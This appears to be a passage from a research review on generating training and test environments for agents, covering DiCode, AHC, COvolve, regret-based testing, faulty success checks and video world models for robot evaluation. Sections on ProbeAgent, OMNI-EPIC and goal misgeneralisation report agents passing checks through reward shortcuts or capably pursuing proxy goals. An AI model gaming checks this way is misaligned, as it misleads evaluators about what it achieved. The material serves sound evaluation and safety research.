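The difference was largest in the later parts of the game. DiCode's agents made iron armour in 47% of episodes, compared with 15% for the best baseline. They reached the Gnomish Mines, two floors below the surface, in 32% of episodes, compared with 9%. They also defeated a gnome warrior in 15% of episodes and a gnome archer in 11%, while no baseline defeated either.

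Plain training with no curriculum was the best baseline, and none of the three UED methods improved on it. These methods could vary only the terrain seed, and no seed starts the agent in the mines next to a gnome. An agent that rarely reaches the mines gets little practice at fighting there.

DiCode therefore leads partly because it has a wider space of levels, and perhaps also because it searches that space better. Separating the two effects would require giving the older methods the same control over starting states, rule settings and goals, which Mitsides and colleagues didn't do.

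DiCode's lead also depends on measuring training in steps instead of hours. On the same type of GPU, DiCode took about 32 hours and plain training about 9. DiCode spent nearly half of its time recompiling the simulator for new levels, and it needed four more GPUs to run the language model. At the same speed, plain training for four billion steps would take about 18 hours, and the same type of agent has a publicly reported return of about 46.6 after that many steps. The comparison is rough because the evaluation differed, but longer plain training could achieve much of DiCode's gain in mean return.

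### Which part of DiCode produced the gain?

Mitsides and colleagues removed parts of the system in turn and ran each version five times. In the goals-only version, the language model still received feedback and chose what the agent should practise, but it couldn't change the starting state or the rules. Mean return fell to 42.82, barely above plain training.

In the version without feedback, the model could still change everything, but its prompt no longer included the parent level or the agent's success rates. Mean return fell to 41.12, slightly below plain training. This version could express the same levels as the full system, so a wider level space did not improve returns here unless the agent's performance guided what the model wrote.

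Feedback and the wider space each did little alone, but together they added seven points. The ablation doesn't fully isolate the effect of feedback, because removing the parent also stopped the model from developing levels step by step, which may have caused some of the loss.

Choosing parents at random lowered the mean less, to 46.44, but success against gnome warriors dropped from 14.7% to 0.6%, and against archers from 11.2% to 0.1%. Apparently, an agent can learn the early and middle game from almost any reasonable sequence of levels, but learning the late game depends on building new levels from the right parents.

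Agents also did worse when smaller language models wrote the levels. With the same prompts and functions, mean return was 45.88 with an 80-billion-parameter model and 44.38 with a 30-billion-parameter one. All three models could in principle have written the same levels, so the difference comes from what they actually wrote. The largest model may have designed better levels, or it may have written more programs that ran. Mitsides and colleagues report the share of working programs only for the full system.

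### The same game without a language model

*Anchor-and-Harvest Curriculum* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the missing comparison. It keeps DiCode's agent but replaces the language model with hand-written rules. Its system, AHC, can also change the starting state, the rule settings and the goal.

AHC begins with a list of 147 practice tasks, each with one target, such as making an iron sword or reaching a particular floor. After each training session it records, or "harvests", the agent's floor, kills, materials and equipment in each of 1,024 parallel games. It later starts an agent on the same floor of a newly generated world, with the same possessions, so the agent can practise from a point it has already reached without replaying the game.

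To choose among ordinary tasks, AHC scores each one as

p(1−p) × Σ v(1−q).

The first part, learnability, is a sum over the target achievement and everything that depends on it, where v is an achievement's reward in points and q is how often the agent already earns it in the real game. Entering the mines scores well, for example, because an agent that can't get there can't fight gnomes either. Tasks the agent has never tried go first, and old tasks get some extra weight so that the agent sees them again.

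Some tasks also start with easier rules, such as weaker enemies or slower hunger. AHC makes them harder when the agent succeeds at least 85% of the time and easier when it succeeds less than 40% of the time. The agent earns 20 extra points for completing a target, and about a fifth of training takes place in the real game, as in DiCode.

After two billion steps, AHC's agents reached a mean return of 46.70, compared with 41.91 for plain training, with three runs of each. A second set of three AHC runs reached 46.08. Zhu and colleagues chose which set to treat as the main one only while revising the paper, so the second deserves equal weight.

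| Training method | What could change between levels | What guided the choice | Mean return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training (Mitsides and colleagues) | Terrain | Nothing | 41.59 |
| DiCode, goals only | Terrain, goal | Language model with feedback | 42.82 |
| DiCode, no feedback | Terrain, starting state, rule settings, goal | Language model without feedback | 41.12 |
| DiCode | Terrain, starting state, rule settings, goal | Language model with feedback | 48.55 |
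| Plain training (Zhu and colleagues) | Terrain | Nothing | 41.91 |
| AHC | Terrain, starting state, rule settings, goal | Hand-written rules with feedback | 46.70 |

AHC's agents also won fights that DiCode's baselines never won. In the first set of runs, they beat a gnome warrior in 20.3% of episodes and an archer in 13.8%. The averages in the second set were 8.8% and 6.8%, but they came almost entirely from one run. Its agent beat a warrior in about a quarter of episodes, while the other two agents did so in 1.8% and 0%. Agents with plain training never beat either enemy in 30,720 test episodes.

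AHC still falls short of DiCode's best result. The published scores come from different software versions, but a collaborator of Zhu and colleagues reran DiCode three times and tested it on the same 1,024 worlds as AHC. The returns were 46.74, 48.64 and 50.93, and their mean is about two points above AHC's. The weakest DiCode run was no better than a typical AHC run, and its agent almost never defeated a gnome. Three runs of each system are too few to determine how large the real gap is.

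Both systems leave most of Craftax unsolved. The maximum possible return is 226, and none of AHC's agents earned any of the nine most valuable achievements, which belong to the deepest floors.

### How much human knowledge went into each system?

AHC relies heavily on human knowledge of the game. Zhu and colleagues copied the game's crafting recipes from the engine by hand, wrote out which achievements depend on which others, and chose the thresholds for unlocking new floors. They also based the design on a detailed study of where a DiCode-style system went wrong. None of this would help in a different game without considerable rewriting.

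DiCode also received a lot of human knowledge, mostly as text. Its prompt includes the crafting recipes, the health and damage of every creature, and how common each ore is. People also wrote the functions that the model calls. The language model contributed by turning this information into a sequence of levels, a step that Zhu and colleagues had to do themselves. The model didn't need good examples to copy. When the four starting levels specified only goals, with no changes to the world or rules, DiCode still reached 47.3 over three runs.

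It isn't clear which of AHC's rules matter. Mean return was 46.10 when the difficulty of each task stayed fixed, and 46.42 when agents no longer inherited harvested progress. With both changes, it was 45.14, although the three runs ranged from 42.7 to 48.2. I find this hard to reconcile with DiCode's goals-only result of 42.82, since the stripped-down AHC also relied heavily on choosing goals. But it still placed useful ore and gave agents some items, and those small changes to the starting state may explain the difference.

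Zhu and colleagues also didn't test random selection among the same assisted tasks, the simplest alternative. Their AHC results show that most of the gain doesn't require a language model, but without that test, they don't show that AHC's selection rules are responsible for it.

### When the rules keep useful levels out

The study that led to AHC shows that a generator's sampled set can easily shrink while its expressible set stays the same. Zhu and colleagues ran DiCode with a 14-billion-parameter model and added checks meant to make the curriculum more sensible. One check kept each target locked until the agent had reached 30% success on every one of that target's prerequisites. In the first set of runs, agents never got above 20% success at entering the mines, so 27 later targets stayed locked.

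A separate check rejected levels that started the agent on a floor it hadn't earned. In one run with this check, none of the 25 levels about gnome warriors started in the mines or deeper, compared with 32 of 33 in the matching run without it. Across three runs, removing the check raised the mean return from 44.59 to 46.61, and agents learned to fight in all three.

Scrambling the list of prerequisites worked even better, with a mean return of 46.99. The scrambled list made little sense as a guide to Craftax, but it no longer kept the important targets locked. This result used a 14-billion-parameter model and is higher than the published score for DiCode with an 80-billion-parameter model. The setups differ, but model size is not the only thing that determines how good the levels are.

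Mean return concealed much of this. The system with all the checks averaged 44.59, and a simpler version without them averaged 44.51. Yet agents from the full system largely failed to learn to defeat a gnome warrior, doing so in 2.2% of episodes, compared with 16.7% for agents from the simpler version.

### Better choices within a fixed set of levels

A language model can also search a fixed space of levels, as GPT-4 does in EnvGen. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Trainee to Trainer*, call this "LLM-as-Environment-Engineer". Their agent is itself a small language model, Qwen3-4B, which learns to solve grid puzzles. Several pieces must reach their own goals without colliding or falling into holes, and sometimes one must wait for another to pass.

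A fixed program generates the puzzles from 24 numbers, three for each of eight grid sizes from 3×3 to 10×10. The three numbers set the share of puzzles of that size, how much of the grid is holes, and how many puzzles require waiting. The first round of training uses random settings. The model then receives a breakdown of its own failures and chooses the settings for the next 4,000 puzzles. It can't add a new kind of obstacle or change the reward.

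All the training puzzles have two pieces, but Chen and colleagues test the model on puzzles with three, four or five. The table shows the percentage of valid solutions.

| Pieces in the test puzzles | Fixed random settings | Untrained model chooses settings | Model being trained chooses settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40.42 | 45.21 | 51.67 |
| 4 | 26.67 | 27.62 | 33.14 |
| 5 | 15.11 | 16.00 | 18.67 |

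The model being trained on the puzzles chose better settings than its untrained version. In its first redesign, the untrained model dropped every grid larger than 6×6. The model in training kept all eight sizes but made only 5% of the puzzles the hardest size, and later cut that to 3%.

These gains depended on the prompt. When Chen and colleagues added details of the training algorithm and reward to it, the results fell to 38.83%, 24.76% and 14.22%, all below those from fixed random settings. They also picked the final prompt from six versions using scores on the test puzzles, which probably makes its advantage look larger than it is.

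The abstract says that the small model outperformed much larger ones such as GPT and Gemini, which the introduction describes as environment designers. In the reported experiments, though, the larger models only solve the puzzles, without any training on them, and do not design training environments.

Chen and colleagues did not include an adaptive baseline that works without a language model. Selecting settings by learnability would also move training away from grids that the agent almost never solves, and might have led to equally good settings. Their results show that adapting the settings can beat keeping them fixed, but not that adapting them requires a language model.

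Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel make a fairer comparison in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026). They give an agent a fixed set of 256 goals in Craftax and compare two ways of choosing among them. One uses learning progress, as OMNI does. The other combines learning progress with a language model's predictions about which goals will help the agent learn others.

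The language model makes these predictions once, before training, as links between goals, each with a strength from 0 to 1. Suppose it gives 0.8 to the link from collecting iron to making an iron pickaxe, and 0.5 to the link from the pickaxe to collecting diamonds. Collecting iron then gets credit of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 towards diamonds, which the method can reduce further because the link is indirect. Goals the agent has already mastered no longer count. The language model also estimates whether the agent is ready to practise a goal it has never achieved, since learning progress offers no guidance for such goals.

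The predictions helped most when the aim was to learn one particular goal, including some goals that agents barely learned when guided by learning progress alone. Across all 256 goals, Pappalardo and colleagues found only a modest improvement for an agent limited to Craftax's basic actions, and a larger one for an agent that could reuse whole behaviours it had already learned. Both methods used the same goals, so these gains came entirely from choosing better among them.

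## What happens when the model is asked to make the agent fail?

DiCode and AHC look for levels that an agent can learn from, whereas a tester looks for levels that the agent fails. The most direct way to find them is to ask a language model to make the agent's score as low as possible. The model then writes harder levels, but an impossible level lowers the score even further, so the tester has to work out whether each failure was caused by the agent or by a flawed level. Even a valid level may be so hard that it shows little about what the agent has learned.

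### How COvolve sets up the contest

*COvolve* (Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) pits two designers against each other. One writes environments and the other writes policies, and GPT-5.2 plays both roles. The agent is a Python program that reads the state of the world and returns an action, whereas DiCode's agent is a neural network that learns by trial and error.

In each round, the policy designer writes several variants of the best existing policy, and COvolve keeps the variant that succeeds most often on the newest level. It then runs every policy on every level so far, for 100 episodes per pair, and records the success rates in a payoff matrix. From this matrix it calculates how often to use each policy:

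p* = arg maxₚ minⱼ Σᵢ pᵢmᵢⱼ.

Here mᵢⱼ is the success rate of policy i on level j, and pᵢ is the probability of using policy i, with the probabilities adding up to 1. The formula gives the mixture of policies whose success rate on its worst level is highest. This mixture is the policy designer's strategy in a Nash equilibrium.

Take two policies and two levels, with these success rates:

| | Level A | Level B |
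|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| New policy | 0.5 | 0.8 |

If COvolve uses the old policy with probability p and the new one otherwise, the mixture succeeds at a rate of 0.5 + 0.4p on level A and 0.8 − 0.5p on level B. The lower of the two rates is highest when they are equal, at p = 1/3, where the mixture succeeds about 63% of the time on both levels. The new policy alone succeeds only 50% of the time on level A, and an even mixture succeeds only 55% of the time on level B.

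The environment designer now writes several variants of the newest level, and COvolve keeps the one on which the mixture does worst. Suppose the old policy succeeds 0% of the time on variant C and 90% on variant D, while the newest policy succeeds 50% of the time on C and 40% on D. The mixture averages 33% on C and 57% on D, so COvolve keeps C, even though D is harder for the newest policy.

The mixture hedges by drawing one policy at random at the start of each episode. The draw doesn't depend on the level, so on level B the mixture still uses the bad policy a third of the time.

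In the navigation and driving tasks, the environment designer's prompt includes the policies' code, so GPT-5.2 can read the program it has been asked to make fail. A search over parameters usually uses only scores. This advantage would mostly disappear if the policy were a neural network, because a language model can't read weights the way it reads code.

### What the contest produced

Sygkounas and colleagues ran COvolve in three domains. In MiniGrid, the agent crosses a maze with locked doors and keys. In a two-dimensional navigation game, a disc has to reach a goal zone without hitting rectangular obstacles. In CARLA, a realistic driving simulator, a car follows a route through a town with traffic lights, pedestrians and other vehicles.

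The levels became harder. Empty grids turned into mazes where the agent had to collect several keys in the right order. On the driving route, cars ahead braked without warning and parked vehicles stuck out into the lane. In one level, GPT-5.2 placed a car beside the road to confuse the policy. The best driving policy, in turn, contains a routine for telling a car parked at the kerb from one stopped in the lane.

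To test transfer, Sygkounas and colleagues ran the policies on levels from outside the contest. In Town02, a CARLA map that COvolve never used, the equilibrium mixture scored 0.71, the latest policy alone scored 0.62, and an even mixture of all the policies scored 0.13. On three standard MiniGrid tests, the equilibrium mixture and the latest policy both scored a perfect 1.00. Those tests are so easy, with at most one locked door, that they can't distinguish the two methods.

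The Town02 result comes from two runs, with standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.09, too few to establish a difference of 0.09. The main results on the generated levels come from a single run, with a second in the appendix, because each run produces its own levels and averaging across runs would mix different tests.

No experiment compares COvolve with an adversary that searches a fixed parameter space. Sygkounas and colleagues call their two baselines "UED-Greedy" and "UED-Uniform", but both rely on the same language model to write levels and differ only in how they use the policies. A classical method would be easy to add in MiniGrid, where the prompt fixes the size of the grid and the number of doors, and GPT-5.2 places the walls, doors, keys and goal. Their positions could all go into θ, and ACCEL could search them.

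The driving levels are harder to match, because few engineers would start with a parameter for how often the car ahead taps its brakes. Adding the parameter is easy once someone has thought of it, so GPT-5.2 may have contributed mainly by generating such ideas. A comparison could have measured that contribution.

Two standard reinforcement learning algorithms also never solved a late evolved level in MiniGrid or one in the navigation task. These failures are limited evidence of how hard the evolved levels are, because one of the algorithms, PPO, solved even the first MiniGrid level only 12% of the time and so would fail almost any harder level.

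### Why the lowest score favours broken levels

If a maze's goal is walled in, every policy has a success rate of zero, and no valid level can score lower. Suppose one in ten of the environment designer's candidates is impossible and nothing screens them out. With five candidates per round, 41% of rounds will include at least one impossible level. The system will keep an impossible level in those rounds unless a valid candidate also reduces the mixture's success rate to zero, and the next round's candidates will then be variants of that impossible level.

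The impossible level also adds a column of zeros to the payoff matrix. Every mixture then has a worst-case success rate of zero, so the formula can no longer determine which mixture is best.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) measured this effect in a game where a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. Walls cut off the cheese in about 18% of the randomly generated mazes. In most runs, when a search kept the mazes where the agent's return was lowest, about 80% of those it kept were unsolvable. Agents trained this way did badly even on ordinary mazes. No language model was involved, so the fault lies in the objective and would affect any generator that can produce unsolvable levels.

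Broken levels distort the results even if the tester samples at random and doesn't search for low scores. Suppose 10% of levels are unsolvable and the agent fails 5% of the valid ones. Out of 1,000 levels, it fails all 100 unsolvable ones and 45 of the 900 valid ones. Of the 145 failures, 100 are artefacts of the test:

0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.10 ÷ 0.145 ≈ 69%.

The problem gets worse as the agent improves, because its real failures become rarer while it still fails the broken levels. The table shows the share of observed failures that are artefacts.

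| Unsolvable levels | Agent fails 20% of valid levels | Agent fails 5% | Agent fails 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 17% | 50% |
| 10% | 36% | 69% | 92% |
| 50% | 83% | 95% | 99% |

When the agent fails 5% of valid levels, a tester who wants artefacts to make up less than a tenth of all failures can tolerate only about one unsolvable level in 180.

### Can anyone solve the level?

Regret, the gap between the best achievable return and the agent's own, is zero on an impossible level and low on a nearly impossible one. On a street where, in 70% of episodes, a pedestrian steps out too late for any driver to stop, a perfect driver succeeds 30% of the time. If the agent does too, its regret is zero. An adversary that minimises the agent's score will still favour this street, but one that maximises regret gains nothing by choosing it. In the cheese mazes, the searches guided by regret quickly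 discarded levels where the mouse couldn't reach the cheese. Sygkounas and colleagues suggest minimax regret as a next step for COvolve.

The best achievable return is hard to estimate. *SPADE*, where both the designer and the agent are language models, uses a hint instead of PAIRED's antagonist. For each environment, the designer writes a hint of a few sentences, and regret is the agent's result with the hint minus its result without it. If the agent succeeds only with the hint, the environment is just beyond its current ability. If it fails both ways, SPADE treats the environment as intractable.

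This works well for choosing training levels, but a tester could miss a serious weakness, because a solvable environment that exposes one will look the same as a broken environment if the hint is too weak to help. Hints can also mislead, and with smaller models the estimated regret sometimes fell below zero.

A more direct way to show that a task is possible is to find a solution. The testing tool AIProbe uses a planner to check whether a task that an agent failed was possible. COvolve gives its environment designer helper functions for the same purpose. In MiniGrid, they search for a path to the goal, taking doors and keys into account, and the program tries up to 1,000 layouts before stopping. In the navigation game, they widen every obstacle by the radius of the disc and check that a path remains. For driving, the safeguards are mostly rules, such as a ban on oversized vehicles and a mechanism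 that breaks up traffic jams. These make it likely that the car can finish the route, but they don't produce a drive that proves it.

Such functions work only for rules that their programmers anticipated. A search written for doors and keys can't confirm that a level with ice or moving walls is solvable. The more freedom a language model has to invent rules, the less a ready-made check can guarantee. COvolve avoids this problem partly by keeping its tasks within familiar rules. A planner may also have access to the whole map while the agent sees only what is in front of its camera. The planner can then solve levels that no policy could solve reliably from the agent's observations.

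*Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports how often generated environments fail these checks. A language model wrote 500 small websites, such as shops and banks, with 6,842 tasks for an agent to carry out. The average site had 12.4 defects. Only 48.6% of the tasks could be completed, because links led nowhere, forms lacked a necessary button, or the database contradicted the page.

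Simple rules for catching broken links and invalid data raised the share of feasible tasks only to 53.2%. Repeated checking and repair, with fixed rules and several language-model verifiers, raised it to 94.8% and took 18 minutes per site. The share of tasks that human testers could complete rose from 36.9% to 91.4%.

This is a large improvement and may be enough for training, but it isn't enough for finding failures. If an agent fails 5% of the feasible tasks, artefacts still make up about 52% of its failures on the repaired sites, compared with about 95% on the original ones.

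### Does the success check measure the right thing?

A solvable level can still produce false results if its success check is wrong, and using regret does little to prevent this. For example, one of OMNI-EPIC's checks let the robot pass by bumping into a wall instead of jumping onto it. If a stronger agent finds such a shortcut and passes, while another agent attempts the real task and fails, the level appears to have high regret.

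*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed count of such errors in tests meant to expose failures. Its system builds computer tasks for language-model agents, such as analysing data and saving a report. Each task comes with a reference solution, and the success check must accept that solution and reject an agent that does nothing. A separate language model then reads the task and its code to look for faults that those two runs can't show.

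The first check, which ran the reference solution and an idle agent, eliminated 349 candidates across 1,451 rounds of building. The reviewer rejected 638 of the remaining 1,102, or 58%. In 565 rounds, it found a shortcut that earned the reward without the intended work. The first check missed these shortcuts because neither the reference solution nor an idle agent would try them.

A rewarded shortcut can let the agent pass without doing the task, while an unstated requirement, which the reviewer found in 255 rounds, can fail an agent that did everything it was told. In another 323 rounds, the check didn't evaluate the requested outcome, which could produce either a false pass or a false failure.

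These figures count attempts, including repeated attempts at one task, so they are not the defect rate of the finished tests. They also depend on the reviewer, which is a language model. Huang and colleagues separately examined nine environments that every tested agent had failed. The reference solution passed in all nine, which suggests that they were solvable, but their manual audit also found wrong expected answers and ambiguous formats.

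A check written in a separate step can still be unreliable. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to write success checks for 222 tasks and tried the checks on 4,993 hidden cases. The models scored between 10.6 and 62.1 out of 100 on a measure that gives equal weight to accepting valid solutions and rejecting invalid ones. They were consistently better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones, so a check may fail an agent that solves a task in an unexpected way.

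The models tested their own checks, but often with solutions based on the same mistaken assumptions as the checks. Yin and colleagues suggest trying several different valid solutions, a stricter requirement than ProbeAgent's single reference solution.

Established benchmarks have similar problems. *Veritas* (2026) reports an audit of Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of difficult tasks for language-model agents. For 27 of the 82 tasks, the official check accepted a wrong answer or rejected a correct one. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes a revision of a well-known coding benchmark that removed 89 of its 731 tasks and repaired another 391. Together these make up about two-thirds of the benchmark, although not every repaired task had been impossible or wrongly marked. Generated tests should therefore be compared with other imperfect tests, but a generator can produce faulty tests far faster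 than people can inspect them.

### Is a hard level a revealing one?

These checks establish that a level is valid, but not whether it is worth running. In their survey of environments for language-model agents, *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) found established ways to evaluate correctness but much less research on diversity, complexity and fidelity to the real world.

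A failure on one valid level may be specific to that level. Huang and colleagues test this with "sibling tasks". If an agent analyses a spreadsheet but stops without saving its report, a sibling might ask it to query a database and save the result. This changes the data and format but keeps the condition thought to cause the failure.

They ran at least three siblings for 94 explanations of failures. The error never recurred in 48 cases and recurred in at least two-thirds of the siblings in only 20, even though one recurrence in several attempts at a sibling was enough to count. In some of the 48 cases, the original explanation may have been wrong, or the agent may simply have slipped once. Either way, a count of failed levels would greatly overstate the number of lasting weaknesses.

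Difficulty is an even poorer guide when an agent has learned the wrong goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an agent that was trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. This is called goal misgeneralisation. The agent remains competent but pursues a proxy goal that earned the same reward as the intended one during training.

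Adding obstacles to the original levels would not have revealed the problem, because an agent that pursues the coin and one that pursues its usual location behave the same way when the coin is there, however hard the route is. An easy level with the coin moved a few steps is enough to tell them apart. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that training in an environment that is ambiguous between two goals may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one elsewhere.

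Some levels can reveal an agent's preferences even when it solves them perfectly. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) placed a language-model agent in small grid worlds. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. Other grids contained a key that opened nothing, but it still influenced the agent's behaviour. One of these grids had two equally short routes, with the useless key on one of them. Both routes are optimal, so an agent that prefers the one with the key has zero regret. Searching for low scores or high regret would miss that preference, so a tester would have to examine the route itself.

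### Can regret find a wrongly learned goal?

If pursuing the proxy lowers the agent's reward, regret can help. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level "distinguishing" if some policy that pursues the proxy perfectly does badly on the true goal. They studied what happens when such levels are rare in training but common afterwards.

Suppose 1% of training levels are distinguishing and returns lie between 0 and 1. An agent that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most 0.01 in average return, so ordinary training barely penalises it. An adversary that maximises regret can give the agent only distinguishing levels, where the loss may be close to 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved both parts of this argument. Training that gets within a small margin ε of the best average return can still produce an agent with the wrong goal if the share of distinguishing levels is at most ε. Training that gets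 within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret produces an agent whose return is within ε of the best on any mixture of levels in the space.

The second guarantee weakens if the agent can't see the whole level. It also assumes that the reward is correct on the distinguishing levels. People wrote a simple reward for the mazes, but a language model that writes its own rewards may get these unusual cases wrong.

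The experiments used three games on a 13×13 grid:

- **Cheese in the Corner.** The mouse should find the cheese, which is usually in the top-left corner. The proxy is to go to the corner.
- **Cheese on a Dish.** The cheese usually sits on a dish, and the proxy is to go to the dish.
- **Keys and Chests.** The mouse earns reward by opening chests, each of which uses up a key. Most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key makes sense. The distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, and an agent that values keys for themselves wastes time on them.

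Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of distinguishing levels in the training supply from one in 100,000 to one in ten, and also tried none and all. They compared domain randomisation with a version of prioritised replay and with ACCEL, then scored each agent on distinguishing levels by both the true goal and the proxy. Where the true score was low, the proxy score was high, which showed that the agents were capably pursuing the wrong goal rather than getting lost.

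With domain randomisation, agents learned the wrong goal in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests when fewer than about 10% of training levels were distinguishing. In Cheese on a Dish, about 1% was enough for them to learn the right goal. Regret-based methods did better in most cases. In Cheese in the Corner, all of them produced agents with the right goal when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some did so with fewer. Their searches had picked out the rare distinguishing levels and replayed them far more often than they occurred in the supply.

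In Cheese on a Dish, domain randomisation with 1.5 billion training steps still performed worse than most of the regret-based methods did with 200 million.

The best results required knowing the exact highest possible return. ACCEL then performed well in all three games, even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing. A shortest-path calculation gives this return for the cheese games, but for Keys and Chests the program had to check 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and opening chests. Nobody could write such a calculation for rules that a language model hasn't invented yet.

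The practical alternative estimates regret from the highest return the agent has ever achieved on the level. This failed in Keys and Chests because distinguishing levels contain few chests, so the agent seldom achieved a high return on them by chance and their estimated regret stayed low. ACCEL then did worse than domain randomisation, because it creates new levels by making small edits to promising ones, and it was picking the wrong levels to edit.

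The regret-based methods also struggled when distinguishing levels were extremely rare, since they can't replay a level they have never drawn. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could move walls and the mouse's starting position but not the cheese. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed edits that moved the cheese, ACCEL prevented the agent from learning the wrong goal, even though the supply of training levels contained no distinguishing ones.

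Each of these levels was a list of positions for walls, the mouse and a few objects, and people had chosen what the list included. Exposing a wrongly learned goal therefore doesn't always require generated code, but the list has to include the cheese's position. If only the walls and the mouse's starting position varied, an agent could have zero regret on every level while pursuing the wrong goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues made the cheese's position a parameter because they already knew which mistake to look for. A language model might propose moving the cheese without that knowledge, but COvolve doesn't test this, since it fixes the goal and prompts the model only for levels that lower the score.

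## What can a learned world model test that a coded simulator cannot?

In a coded simulator, moving the cheese in a maze only requires changing a pair of coordinates. Adding a person's hand next to a block that a robot is about to grab takes far more work, because someone has to model the hand and make it look real enough that a robot trained on camera images reacts as it would in a real room. A learned world model can instead start from a photograph edited to include the hand. So far, such models have worked best for testing what a robot chooses to reach for, and their predictions get much worse once the robot touches something.

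### How predicted video replaces a simulator

Most of the world models used to test robots are action-conditioned video models, which predict the next frames of a video from the earlier frames and the agent's actions. A test begins with a single frame, such as a photograph of a table. The policy receives the frame and proposes an action, and the model predicts the frames that would follow. This repeats from the newest frame until time runs out. Language models can simulate software in a similar way, by predicting a tool's output.

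A coded simulator keeps a record of every object's position and draws its images from that record. A video model has only the frames, usually in compressed form. A tester therefore doesn't have to build any objects, and a level can be just an image and an instruction. But the tester also can't set a table's friction or look up whether a cup is upright. The success check has to rely on the video, and a planner like COvolve's has no map to search for a solution. The video model also doesn't guarantee that the cup will still exist in the next frame, whereas an engine like Craftax would.

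OMNI-EPIC's programs can define new rules, such as a bridge whose segments rise and fall. A video model applies the patterns it learned in training to whatever image it receives. It can produce levels with a very wide range of appearances and starting states, but its rules are much harder to change on purpose.

### From Genie to Genie 4

Google DeepMind's Genie is a series of general-purpose world models. The first, from March 2024, generated two-dimensional worlds, and Genie 2, from that December, generated three-dimensional ones, according to the encyclopedia article *Genie (world model)*. Google DeepMind (2024) suggested that Genie 2 could provide an endless supply of new worlds for training and evaluating future agents. But its worlds lasted 60 seconds at most and often broke down much sooner, according to Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state of its simulated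 worlds*.

Genie 3 generates worlds in real time, at 24 frames a second, and keeps them consistent for a few minutes. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) describes placing SIMA, Google DeepMind's agent for three-dimensional virtual worlds, inside these worlds and giving it goals. Genie 3 received SIMA's actions but not its goals. This matters because a world model given the goal might show the agent reaching it whatever the agent did. Users can also type in changes while the world is running, such as new weather or a new character, so a tester could introduce an unexpected event halfway through an episode.

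*Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced the latest version of Genie, with sound and more advanced physics, on 27 October 2026. Three weeks later, it became available to subscribers of Google's AI Ultra plan (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*). It supports only about a minute of continuous interaction, less than Genie 3. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page says objects can drift or change as a simulation goes on, and lists teaching new skills to agents like SIMA in simulated worlds as a future application.

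It also describes an early robotics experiment in which the language model Gemini 4 Argon writes a step-by-step plan for a task and passes the steps to Genie 4 as captions. This may produce good robot videos, but it would be a risky way to test a policy, because the captions describe what should happen, so the video could show a step succeeding even if the policy's actions would have failed.

The self-driving company Waymo built its own world model on Genie 3 in February 2026, according to the encyclopedia article. Neither Parker-Holder and Fruchter nor the Genie 4 page compares an agent's behaviour in a generated world with its behaviour anywhere else, but researchers have made that comparison for robots.

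### Checking generated video against real robots

Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, further trained Veo 2, Google's text-to-video model, on robot recordings so that it could predict future images from a current image and a sequence of robot poses. Their robot, ALOHA 2, has two arms and four cameras: one overhead, one at the side and one on each wrist. The model generates all four views together as tiles of one image, which helps keep them consistent.

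The policies were eight checkpoints, or saved versions, of a Gemini Robotics model that plans one second of movement at a time. Choromanski and colleagues gave them five tasks, such as putting grapes into one compartment of a box, in 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Some instructions contained spelling mistakes, and others were in Spanish. Each simulated episode lasted eight seconds, and people watched the videos and marked each one a success or failure. The whole study included more than 1,600 trials on real robots for comparison.

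The simulator ranked the eight checkpoints in much the same order as the real trials did, but it underestimated their success rates. It was therefore better at comparing policies than at estimating how often each would fail.

Choromanski and colleagues then tested the policies in scenes unlike those in training. An image-editing model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, changed the overhead photograph to match a written description, for instance by adding a pink brush. A separately trained version of Veo 2 generated the other three camera views from the edited photograph. If the task involved the new object, the policy's instruction was changed too.

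They made four kinds of change: a coloured cloth in the background, a small soft toy, a large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle. They then built matching scenes in the real world and ran five of the checkpoints in them.

To measure how well the simulator ranked policies or kinds of change, they used a score called mean maximum rank violation:

MMRV = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ V(i, j).

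Here n is the number of items in the ranking. V(i, j) is zero if the simulator puts items i and j in the same order as the real trials do. Otherwise, it is the difference between their real success rates. The score therefore penalises swapping two items with very different real success rates more than swapping two with similar rates.

Take three kinds of change with these success rates:

| | Real trials | Simulator |
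|---|---|---|
| Small toy | 80% | 50% |
| Cloth | 60% | 20% |
| New object | 50% | 30% |

The simulator puts the cloth and the new object in the wrong order. Their real rates differ by 0.1, so each has a maximum violation of 0.1, while the small toy has none. The score is (0 + 0.1 + 0.1) ÷ 3, or about 0.07. The score doesn't measure how far the simulator's rates are from the real ones, and here they are 20 to 40 percentage points too low.

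For the policy that did best in ordinary scenes, the real study's score across kinds of change was 0.06, and the correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.86. The simulator correctly predicted that toys would matter least, the background more, and a new object most. But if the correlation was calculated from only four points, one for each kind of change, it would have to exceed 0.95 to be significant at the 5% level.

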